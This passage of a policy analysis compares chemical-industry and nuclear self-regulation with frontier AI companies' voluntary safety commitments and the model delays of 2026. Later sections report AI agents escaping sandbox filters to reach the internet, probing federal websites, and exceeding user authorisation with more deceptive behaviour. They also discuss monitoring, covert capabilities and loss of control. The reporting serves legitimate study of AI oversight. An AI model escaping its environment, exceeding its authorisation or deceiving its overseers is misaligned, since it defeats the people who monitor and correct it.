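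Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and did not catch up. In the simpler calculations they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference stopped being statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and King and Lenox found that the industry improved faster after 1990. But the acceleration came from non-members, while members carried on at their old pace, which weakens the argument that the programme raised standards for everybody.

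Comparing members with non-members can mislead if companies join because they are in trouble. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that were unrelated to pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member.

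The study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by an average of 4% a year, so the increase from joining would cancel out more than three years of average cuts.

The increase is less certain than the lack of improvement. An earlier version of the work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found no effect on average. Only a few of its calculations showed increases, of 7% to 9%. The method could also give a wrong result if Dow reacted to the pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana. Still, membership could plausibly make a company worse. King and Lenox suggest that it works like insurance, because a member that has an accident can say it was following accepted practice. A company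 with that defence has less to fear from critics and may spend less on satisfying them.

### A better reputation

The programme did much more for the industry's standing with investors. Barnett and King followed 735 companies with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000 and examined 92 accidents that injured or killed someone. For each accident, they measured how far the other companies' share prices moved from their expected path over the next five days.

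| Period | Average loss to other companies in the same line of business |
| --- | --- |
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

In the middle period, after Bhopal, a company worth $10 billion could expect to lose $110 million, or 1.1% of its value, because of another company's accident. Over all 21 years, the companies that had the accidents lost about 1% of their value on average. Bystanders in the middle period therefore seem to have lost about as large a share of their value as the companies at fault.

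Barnett and King found no sign that the effect faded gradually with time, as it might have if investors were simply forgetting Bhopal. They also found that the improvement came from accidents at member companies, which no longer hurt the rest of the industry. This protected non-members as much as members.

Barnett and King think better communication explains it. Members held thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and it improved its emergency centre so that experts could quickly explain what had leaked. After visiting an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his old fears. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much companies communicated. Chemical companies began reporting their emissions to the government in 1987, and having those figures may also have calmed investors.

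Chemical companies cared enough about their reputation to organise Responsible Care, a programme covering most of the industry's output. It seems to have repaired that reputation without reducing how much the companies polluted the air around their plants. This weakens the case for relying on reputation to restrain companies.

### Fewer accidents

But accidents are arguably the fairer test, since Bhopal was one. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and reached a much more favourable result. It estimated that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A simpler method, matching member plants with similar non-member plants, put the benefit at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

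The smaller estimate is easier to believe. Slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that member plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 at other plants. If the larger estimate is right, members would have had about 4.3 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. Members did run more dangerous plants, but that seems unlikely to explain such a big gap. The larger estimate also passed only a loose test of statistical significance, and the effect on fatal accidents did not pass even that. Even if the smaller estimate of 0.66 is right, the programme prevented a little under a third of the accidents that members would otherwise have had.

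To explain why the same companies became safer but no cleaner, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that accidents cost a company money in damages and insurance, and that workers already want to avoid injury. Closer attention from managers is often enough to prevent accidents. Cutting emissions can mean rebuilding a production line, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so companies got little in return. Self-regulation did most to reduce harms that were already costing companies money. This resembles the evidence from share prices, which fell far more when companies harmed their customers than when they harmed strangers.

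### Adding outside auditors

These studies suggest that the programme needed someone to check members' compliance, and the association came to the same view. Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, said the association was seriously considering the critical research and had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member had to be certified by an outside auditor.

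No one has detected an effect from third-party certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after its introduction, at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no significant effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same period.

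Serious accidents are rare, so Li and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit. But certification might do little because the auditors mainly checked that a company had a management system. In the voluntary reviews of the 1990s, according to Nash, reviewers confirmed that a company had a written plan for transport accidents but did not judge whether the plan was any good. The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar weakness, since its auditors check whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

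### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The best case for self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and confused operators let part of a reactor core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The containment building held and little radiation escaped, but the owner lost the reactor, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. Utilities elsewhere realised that another accident could end the whole industry, and they set up a self-regulatory body. Its founding chairman said that each of them was "a hostage of each other licensee", an idea that gave Joseph Rees's history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), its title.

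That body was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities created in December 1979, shortly after a presidential commission on the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes how INPO worked in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors.

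INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on the site, and a week or two writing and reviewing its report. On site, inspectors watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and looked at how managers reacted to mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they taught people to tick boxes.

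INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president took the utilities' chief executives into a private room and showed them everybody's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant should shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1.

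Utilities also paid less to insure sites with good grades against damage and lost production. Their insurer, a mutual company owned by the industry, expected every utility to belong to INPO or arrange equally strict oversight some other way, and none had ever tried the alternative. INPO was cheap to run, with a 2010 budget of $99 million, or just under $1 million per reactor.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO kept its grades from the public, but it met with the NRC four times a year and warned the agency of serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

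The best-known test of this arrangement was at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and carried out more inspections, but the utility's response did not satisfy it. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the utility's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Two years of pressure from peers had achieved little until the government closed the plant, though people in the industry remember the case as proof of INPO's power.

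### How much safer reactors became

By most measures American reactors improved greatly. The Oil Spill Commission reports far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall since the 1980s in what it calls collective radiation accident rates. In 1980 reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they were capable of producing, and from the early 2000s they produced about 90%, largely because they broke down less. INPO once told the Senate that 31 plants had reached its top grade, the most ever, but INPO's own grades are weak evidence that it worked.

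No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. The country's commercial reactors had run for a combined 500 years or so before that accident, and they have run for more than 4,000 since. If the risk had stayed at one meltdown per 500 reactor-years, we would have expected eight more, with about a one in 3,000 chance of seeing none. But one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If the true risk had always been one per 5,000 reactor-years, there would have been a 10% chance of an accident by 1979 and a 45% chance of none in the next 4,000 reactor-years. So reactors probably became safer, but the record doesn't prove it.

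It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. After the accident the NRC also demanded better control rooms, more training and new emergency procedures. Many reactors were new in 1979, and engineers learn to run a machine better with experience. Several of the least reliable plants closed in the 1990s, which raised the industry's average. Financial incentives also helped. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) examined reactors that utilities had sold to companies competing in deregulated electricity markets. Their safety did not get worse after the sale, and some measures improved.

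INPO covered every operator at the same time, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, the way they could for chemicals. Rees thought INPO had been highly successful, and the details of Peach Bottom make it hard to believe that it had no effect. But researchers can't separate its influence from the regulator's using the numbers alone.

INPO and the NRC also missed damage that built up over years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. In a May 2004 report, Congress's audit office told the NRC to deal with the underlying problems more aggressively.

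### Why one industry did better

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions | Expulsion in theory, mild pressure in practice | Bad grades in front of other chief executives, dearer insurance, a warning to the regulator |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, with optional outside review from 1994 | About 20 inspectors at every site every two years |
| Number of companies | Between 130 and 190 members, and many more outside | 26 utilities in 2010, all of them members |
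| Rivalry between members | Competed for customers | Mostly local monopolies when INPO began |
| Regulator in reserve | Agencies with no role in the programme | An agency that worked with INPO and could close a reactor |

The two programmes differed in all five respects, so we can't tell which differences mattered by comparing them. Other evidence narrows it down a little. Responsible Care added outside auditors in 2005 and left much else unchanged, with no measurable benefit. This suggests that inspection is not enough when companies that fail face few consequences.

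The trade association for chemical distributors went further. Nash reports that it required outside checks and expelled three companies in 1995, and later nine more, for refusing to cooperate. It was stricter because the manufacturers that supplied its members demanded it, and a distributor with bad practices risked losing its suppliers. Nobody had yet measured whether this made distributors safer, but it shows that a trade association can punish its members when their business depends on it.

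*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

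These results complicate the idea that fear of government makes companies behave. A company may make a promise under threat, but if it does so only to escape punishment, it has little reason to keep that promise once the threat has passed. Regular inspections are better at making companies keep their promises. Nuclear power fits this fairly well, since utilities founded INPO under pressure and the NRC continued to inspect them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement, and their finding about poor compliers means that self-regulation is least effective at companies with poor compliance records, which need it most.

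It also matters whether the body that sets the standards lobbies for the industry. INPO left lobbying to others, but the American Petroleum Institute lobbied against new regulation while writing many of the safety standards for offshore drilling. Industry officials told the Oil Spill Commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already manage. The government copied many of those standards into its own rules. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both.

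### Could AI companies do the same?

Frontier AI has one clear advantage over both industries, which is that it has fewer companies. Six signed the White House accord, while INPO oversaw 26 utilities in 2010, and the six chief executives could easily meet to compare grades. Each company also bears more of the damage that its own carelessness does to the industry.

But AI companies depend less on one another's good behaviour than utilities did. After the accident at Three Mile Island, no other utility gained customers, because households had to buy power from the local company. When an AI company has a scandal, users can switch to a rival within minutes, and the rush to download Claude after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon suggests that some would. An accident at OpenAI could bring Anthropic both stricter rules and new customers, and it is hard to predict which would matter more. The authorities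 also don't always blame the whole industry, as when California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

This difference in rivalry is the main reason to doubt that AI companies could copy INPO. In 1979 most utilities were monopolies, and state officials set their prices to cover their costs. A utility that spent more on safety could usually recover the money from its customers, and it lost nothing by teaching another utility how to avoid an accident. For an AI company, the largest cost of safety is often delay, which Gan estimates can reach billions of dollars a month, compared with the roughly $1 million a year per reactor that INPO asked for.

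Hausman's results are the best reply to this argument, because they show that reactors can stay safe when their owners compete. But those owners were competing to sell the same electricity from existing plants. A reactor earned nothing during an unexpected shutdown, so owners made more money by running it well. AI companies are competing to release something new first, and the precautions that slow them down most are often ones their customers will never notice.

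Rivalry would also make inspection harder. Much of INPO's expertise came from engineers on loan from other utilities, who took good ideas back to their own companies. Google would be very unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers spend two weeks studying how it trains its models. Independent evaluators such as METR could do the inspections instead, if they could pay well enough to attract people who understand the latest systems. INPO matched its industry's salaries, which would be very expensive in AI.

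Even well-funded inspectors would need to know what good practice looks like. Reactors change slowly, and by 1979 the US Navy had been running them for more than two decades. INPO could visit a site every two years and find much the same reactor. An AI company may release several generations of models in that time, and even the best companies have received poor grades for their plans to control far more capable systems. Inspectors could still check basic precautions, such as the monitoring that was missing from OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face attack.

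The accord contains no sanctions. The companies could agree on some, but American antitrust law limits how far competitors may go in punishing one another. King and Lenox give this as one reason the chemical association was lenient. An agreement to delay new models would carry even greater legal risk, because it would restrict what customers can buy. Congress could remove this obstacle by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law.

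AI companies only partly have a regulator in reserve. The US government showed in June that it could force a company to withdraw its models, a power much like the NRC's power to close a reactor. But the NRC also licenses every plant and keeps its own inspectors on site, so it can check what INPO tells it. No federal agency does the same for AI companies. In Short and Toffel's terms, AI companies face an occasional threat and very little steady surveillance, which is close to the opposite of what made other companies keep their promises.

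Nuclear and AI accidents may also differ in whether they damage the owner's property, though people discuss this difference less. A meltdown destroys the owner's reactor, so the owner has a strong reason to prevent one even if it cares nothing about the neighbours, and the industry's insurer has a reason to check. An AI system that escapes might do great damage elsewhere while leaving its developer's data centres intact. In this respect, loss of control is more like the chemical industry's pollution, which Responsible Care failed to reduce, than like its accidents.

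The chemical distributors may offer AI a more realistic model than the utilities do. Their association became strict because the chemical manufacturers that supplied them insisted, and AI developers also depend on a handful of suppliers, for chips and computing power. Nvidia or Microsoft could refuse to serve a developer that would not let inspectors in. This would also affect companies that had not signed any agreement, though not those using Chinese chips or their own. The chemical manufacturers insisted because Responsible Care required them to audit their distributors' environmental and safety practices. The White House accord puts no such duty on suppliers of chips or computing power, and for now they earn more when their customers race.

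## What has slowed AI companies so far

If AI companies restrain themselves mainly because they fear government action and damage to their reputations, we would expect them to keep the promises that outsiders can check and neglect the rest. We would also expect them to be less willing to hold back a model when nobody outside the company knows what is wrong with it. There is now a short record to compare with these predictions, since AI companies have been making public promises since 2023 and withheld or delayed several models in 2026.

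### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to let outside experts test their models before release, to develop ways of marking content made by AI, and to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who steals them can use to run the model. Nine more companies signed over the following year, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

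In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company has good reason not to describe its security measures, so a zero may only mean that it didn't disclose them. But when Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, more than three years after the promise, Amodei gave the security of its weights as a main reason. The standard for security has risen, because a stolen model would do far more damage now. Still, outsiders had little basis for trusting other companies' security if one of the more careful companies wasn't satisfied with its own.

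Companies went further in the Seoul promises of May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and state what level of risk they would consider intolerable by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level.

Whether a company has published a safety framework is about the easiest thing in AI safety for an outsider to check. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework. Missing the deadline does not seem to have bothered Mistral's investors, who still valued the company in the billions seven months later.

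### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the French nonprofit SaferAI, examined the 12 frameworks that did exist. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company so that somebody is responsible. They scored each company on each criterion from 0%, if its framework never mentioned the matter, to 100%. A company scored lower for writing that it "may consider" a step than for writing that it would take it.

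| Company | Overall | Treating risks | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Best clause from any company, combined | 54% | 54% | 75% |

Low scores are expected when a young industry is held to the standards of older ones. The last row is harder to excuse, because a typical company could have tripled its score by copying clauses that its competitors had already published. If the race to the top were strong, companies should have been doing this, particularly on governance, where the gap between the best practice and the median was widest.

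The frameworks were weakest on loss of control, the danger that matters most here. Stelling and colleagues found measures against it "vastly underdeveloped", because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Cohere, a Canadian developer, left out AI systems that act or copy themselves on their own because it considered studies of the danger immature. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most of the 12 did not mention a senior executive in charge of risk.

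These scores measure what companies wrote, and what they do can be better or worse. A company with good safety practices but a thin document will score badly. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A draft of the framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final version of the framework left them out. SaferAI also had a stake in one score because it had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third.

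California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make weaker ones, such as a promise to pause "as appropriate", which is almost impossible to break.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A clause from April 2025 lets OpenAI relax its safeguards ("may adjust our requirements") after a rival's dangerous release. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not add much to the danger, and announce what it was doing.

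Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. Axios reported that under the February 2026 version, Anthropic will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lead of a few months is not significant, this policy will seldom require Anthropic to delay a model.

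The theory of races explains why a company would want such a clause. But Kaplan's claim that stopping alone helps nobody is too strong if Gan's model is roughly right. In that model, one company that slows down alone still achieves about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

A promise that depends on what rivals do can be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep to a slow pace because each knows that if it starts racing, the other will too. But those firms also slow down when their rival does, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses only let them speed up. If every company has such a clause, the most reckless developer can release all the others from their promises. OpenAI or Anthropic could fix this by also promising to match a competitor's slowdown, provided outsiders could verify it.

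The public seems to have paid little attention to the change. People rushed to download Claude within days of the change, rewarding the company for its break with the Pentagon, which was easier to understand than the promise it was weakening. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the companies could have avoided the problem by pushing years earlier to turn their voluntary commitments into law. They would then not have had to wonder whether their rivals were keeping theirs.

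### Models that companies held back in 2026

The table lists the main cases in which a company withheld a model or interrupted its training without a government order. The last column is a judgement, and some entries could reasonably be disputed.

| What the company held back | For how long | Stated reason | Who knew of the danger beforehand | Explanation that fits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
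| Anthropic: public release of Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Nine weeks, until a similar model came out with safeguards | Its skill at hacking | Anthropic | Conviction, or fear of blame for cyberattacks |
| OpenAI: some training, and work on its Astra model (August) | About two weeks for the training | The Hugging Face incident, and Astra's possible skill at hacking | Everyone knew of the incident, but only OpenAI knew about Astra | Fear for reputation and fear of governments |
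| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | An agent reached the internet | OpenAI | Fear of another scandal, and a fault to repair |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | For good, though a successor came out in November | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | OpenAI's researchers | Fear of losing customers' trust |
| Anthropic: training of its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Security of its weights, and alignment | Anthropic | Conviction, and protecting its own secrets |

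Axios reported that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but a less certain gain in finding them.

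A company that cared only about money might have restricted Mythos too, since investigators could have traced a large attack back to it. Fear of officials is a less likely motive, because Anthropic drew the Trump administration into supervising AI releases by announcing how dangerous the model was.

Restricting a release also does little to slow a race. Anthropic kept developing its models, and by mid-July it had a slightly more capable one that only its own staff could use. Delays in training matter more than delays in release because loss of control can begin inside a company.

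OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence that reputation and the prospect of government action can slow an AI company. The company's part in the attack on Hugging Face was already public, and state attorneys general had written to it. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was pausing work on its next model, Astra, and could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, it cited both Astra and the Hugging Face incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that by then the company had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety.

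OpenAI's own promises may also have contributed to the delay. Its safety framework requires strong safeguards for models at the highest level, "Critical", even during development, so OpenAI was doing roughly what it had said it would do. But the delay was short, and Astra came out in early September, about four weeks after the first announcement.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filters around its closed environment and used it to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (Beijing Business Today, 北京商报, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident and its pause in frontier model training on 25 September.

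OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the start of the company's training pause to 20 September, which, if correct, was five days before outsiders heard anything. The pause had looked like damage control because Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it came hours after the company disclosed other incidents, in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites.

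When OpenAI's staff saw agents getting forbidden access to the internet in May, the company kept testing. A less serious escape in September led it to stop training, testing and using its best models with tools. The Hugging Face scandal had happened in between, and OpenAI had every reason to expect that prosecutors, senators and journalists would find out about another escape. This change is probably the strongest evidence that outside pressure has affected how a frontier company treats a danger only it knows about.

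But OpenAI also learned from the scandal where such behaviour could lead. Leaders who did not care about their reputation but did not want their models to escape would have been more careful the second time too. OpenAI had also installed better monitoring by then, so it found out within minutes, when stopping could still help.

The pressure came mostly from the states, the press and individual members of Congress. Fear of a new federal law was probably not the main reason. That week Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

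A shortage of chips may have made the decision to pause easier. Nine days before the pause, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had closed its $200-a-month plan to new customers because Astra was using so much computing power. OpenAI could presumably use some of the idled training chips to serve customers, so an 11-day pause would have hurt it less than when demand was lower.

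### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six weeks

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The model was more persistent than its predecessor at finishing tasks, but it went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Reuters also reported that the model was more deceptive (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

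OpenAI's decision to hold the model back became public the day before its president was due at the White House to sign the accord, and the timing suited the company. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back regardless of the accord, because customers would soon notice an agent that exceeded its instructions. The company was selling a replacement within about two months.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by fear. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than it then had. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Nobody outside the company was demanding a delay to this particular model, and hardly anyone would have known it was late if Anthropic had said nothing.

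Gan's estimates imply that the delay would cost a company worth $1 trillion between $4 billion and $35 billion if the finished model came out six weeks later. Anthropic might make up some of the time. A reader of StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong asked whether the company had just finished training one set of models and would spend the weeks refining them, as it may have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would blow the whistle if the pause were a sham. That is a good reason to doubt outright deception, but a company can describe a natural gap in its schedule favorably without telling its staff to lie.

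Anthropic also had a selfish reason to protect its weights, because a thief would get for free what the company had spent heavily to build. That reason would hold even if customers and officials never learned of the theft. It doesn't explain the work on alignment, or the 14-day wait Anthropic now plans before using a new frontier model in research to improve the next one.

The timing of Anthropic's announcement fits more than one explanation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that it came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, when the balance of power in Washington was about to change. If Anthropic had expected the delay to impress investors, it might have announced it before selling them shares. But the new Congress may be more willing to regulate, and a company that has already slowed down will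 be better placed to influence it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Anthropic's record as mixed. The company sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, circumstances force its decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see. The six-week delay looks most like a case of doing the right thing despite the disadvantage, which makes it evidence that Anthropic acted out of conviction.

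Governments caused two more interruptions directly:

- Export controls took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days in June.
- OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### What the list leaves out

Every case in the table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have held models back without disclosing it. The stated reasons come from the companies themselves, which are unlikely to say that they delayed a model because they feared government action.

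Companies have the most to gain from announcing restraint when it makes them look good, or when a newspaper is about to report it anyway, as the *Wall Street Journal* did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A leader who quietly cancels a dangerous experiment because it seems wrong gets no credit, and the case goes unpublished. The published cases therefore probably overstate the share of restraint that is due to reputation. But they can also miss restraint that is due to reputation, because if fear of a scandal stops a company from starting a project, there is no postponement to report. We can't tell which of these omissions is larger.

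The known delays are also short compared with the delay a common rule might cause. OpenAI's two announced pauses in training add up to 25 days, though one large training run stayed on hold for longer. In Gan's model, a common rule would add more than four years.

### Pressure from employees

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. The signers acknowledged that no company was in a position to slow down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

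The staff addressed their demand to Washington, although the petition looks like a revolt. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A petition that management helped write puts little pressure on management. It is better evidence that staff and leaders shared a fear and both wanted somebody else to solve the problem of going first.

Resignations were more confrontational. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. On 8 September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he was leaving and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's account of the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. But he stayed at Anthropic, which he thought was trying its best.

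In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. Because he worked on safety there, his view is some evidence that conviction alone will not restrain even the companies that care most about safety.

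Senior leaders at OpenAI had also become alarmed. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. That same week, Altman told staff at a meeting that he was considering a pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui links the change of mood to resignations, public warnings from former researchers and the company's disclosures about its agents.

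By November, some staff at both companies wanted to stop training new models altogether. Six days after Axios reported this, Amodei confirmed part of the story, saying Anthropic had delayed its releases and the training of its next model, according to VandeHei and Allen.

The employees were clearly acting from conviction. They objected to models that customers had never seen, and people like Coxon and Benton gave up well-paid jobs over it. If the companies had kept the models secret from all outsiders forever, the employees would have had even more reason to object.

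So far, staff seem to need outside help to change a decision their leaders want to keep. Basu reported that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before the agents began hacking. They became much more receptive once the danger had made headlines. Anthropic's leaders already said much the same things as their staff, so outsiders can't tell who persuaded whom. On balance, pressure from employees is mostly a matter of conviction, and it influences leaders who don't share that conviction because they fear losing staff.

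Resigning removes the most worried people from the company, so the next proposal to delay a model has fewer supporters inside. Benton, at least, will keep checking the companies from METR. OpenAI staff revolted in November 2023 to bring back Altman, but no group of that size has publicly threatened to leave over safety.

### Models that could not do much harm

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that risk is low. Its first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the skills they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Further claims concern how likely the models are to have bad aims and whether Anthropic's safeguards would catch them.

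Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

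The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A company that wanted only a good reputation would probably not have invited such a verdict or allowed its publication.

If METR is right, there has been no catastrophe so far because models are too limited, not because companies delayed some of them in 2026. A company with careless leaders and equally limited models would probably have avoided one too. Fear of scandal and of governments may still be the main reason for the delays, but the lack of a catastrophe would not be evidence that these pressures are strong enough to prevent one.

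Limited capability also restrains AI companies, though they are working hard to overcome it. METR's judgements over the year show this restraint weakening. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results. In May, METR (2026) thought the company's report did not adequately support this claim, but agreed that the risk was low because the models were not capable enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could no longer use them to set an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged that the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

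By November METR was less comfortable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had not concluded that they had crossed it. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous report, so it was both setting the threshold and deciding whether its models had reached it.

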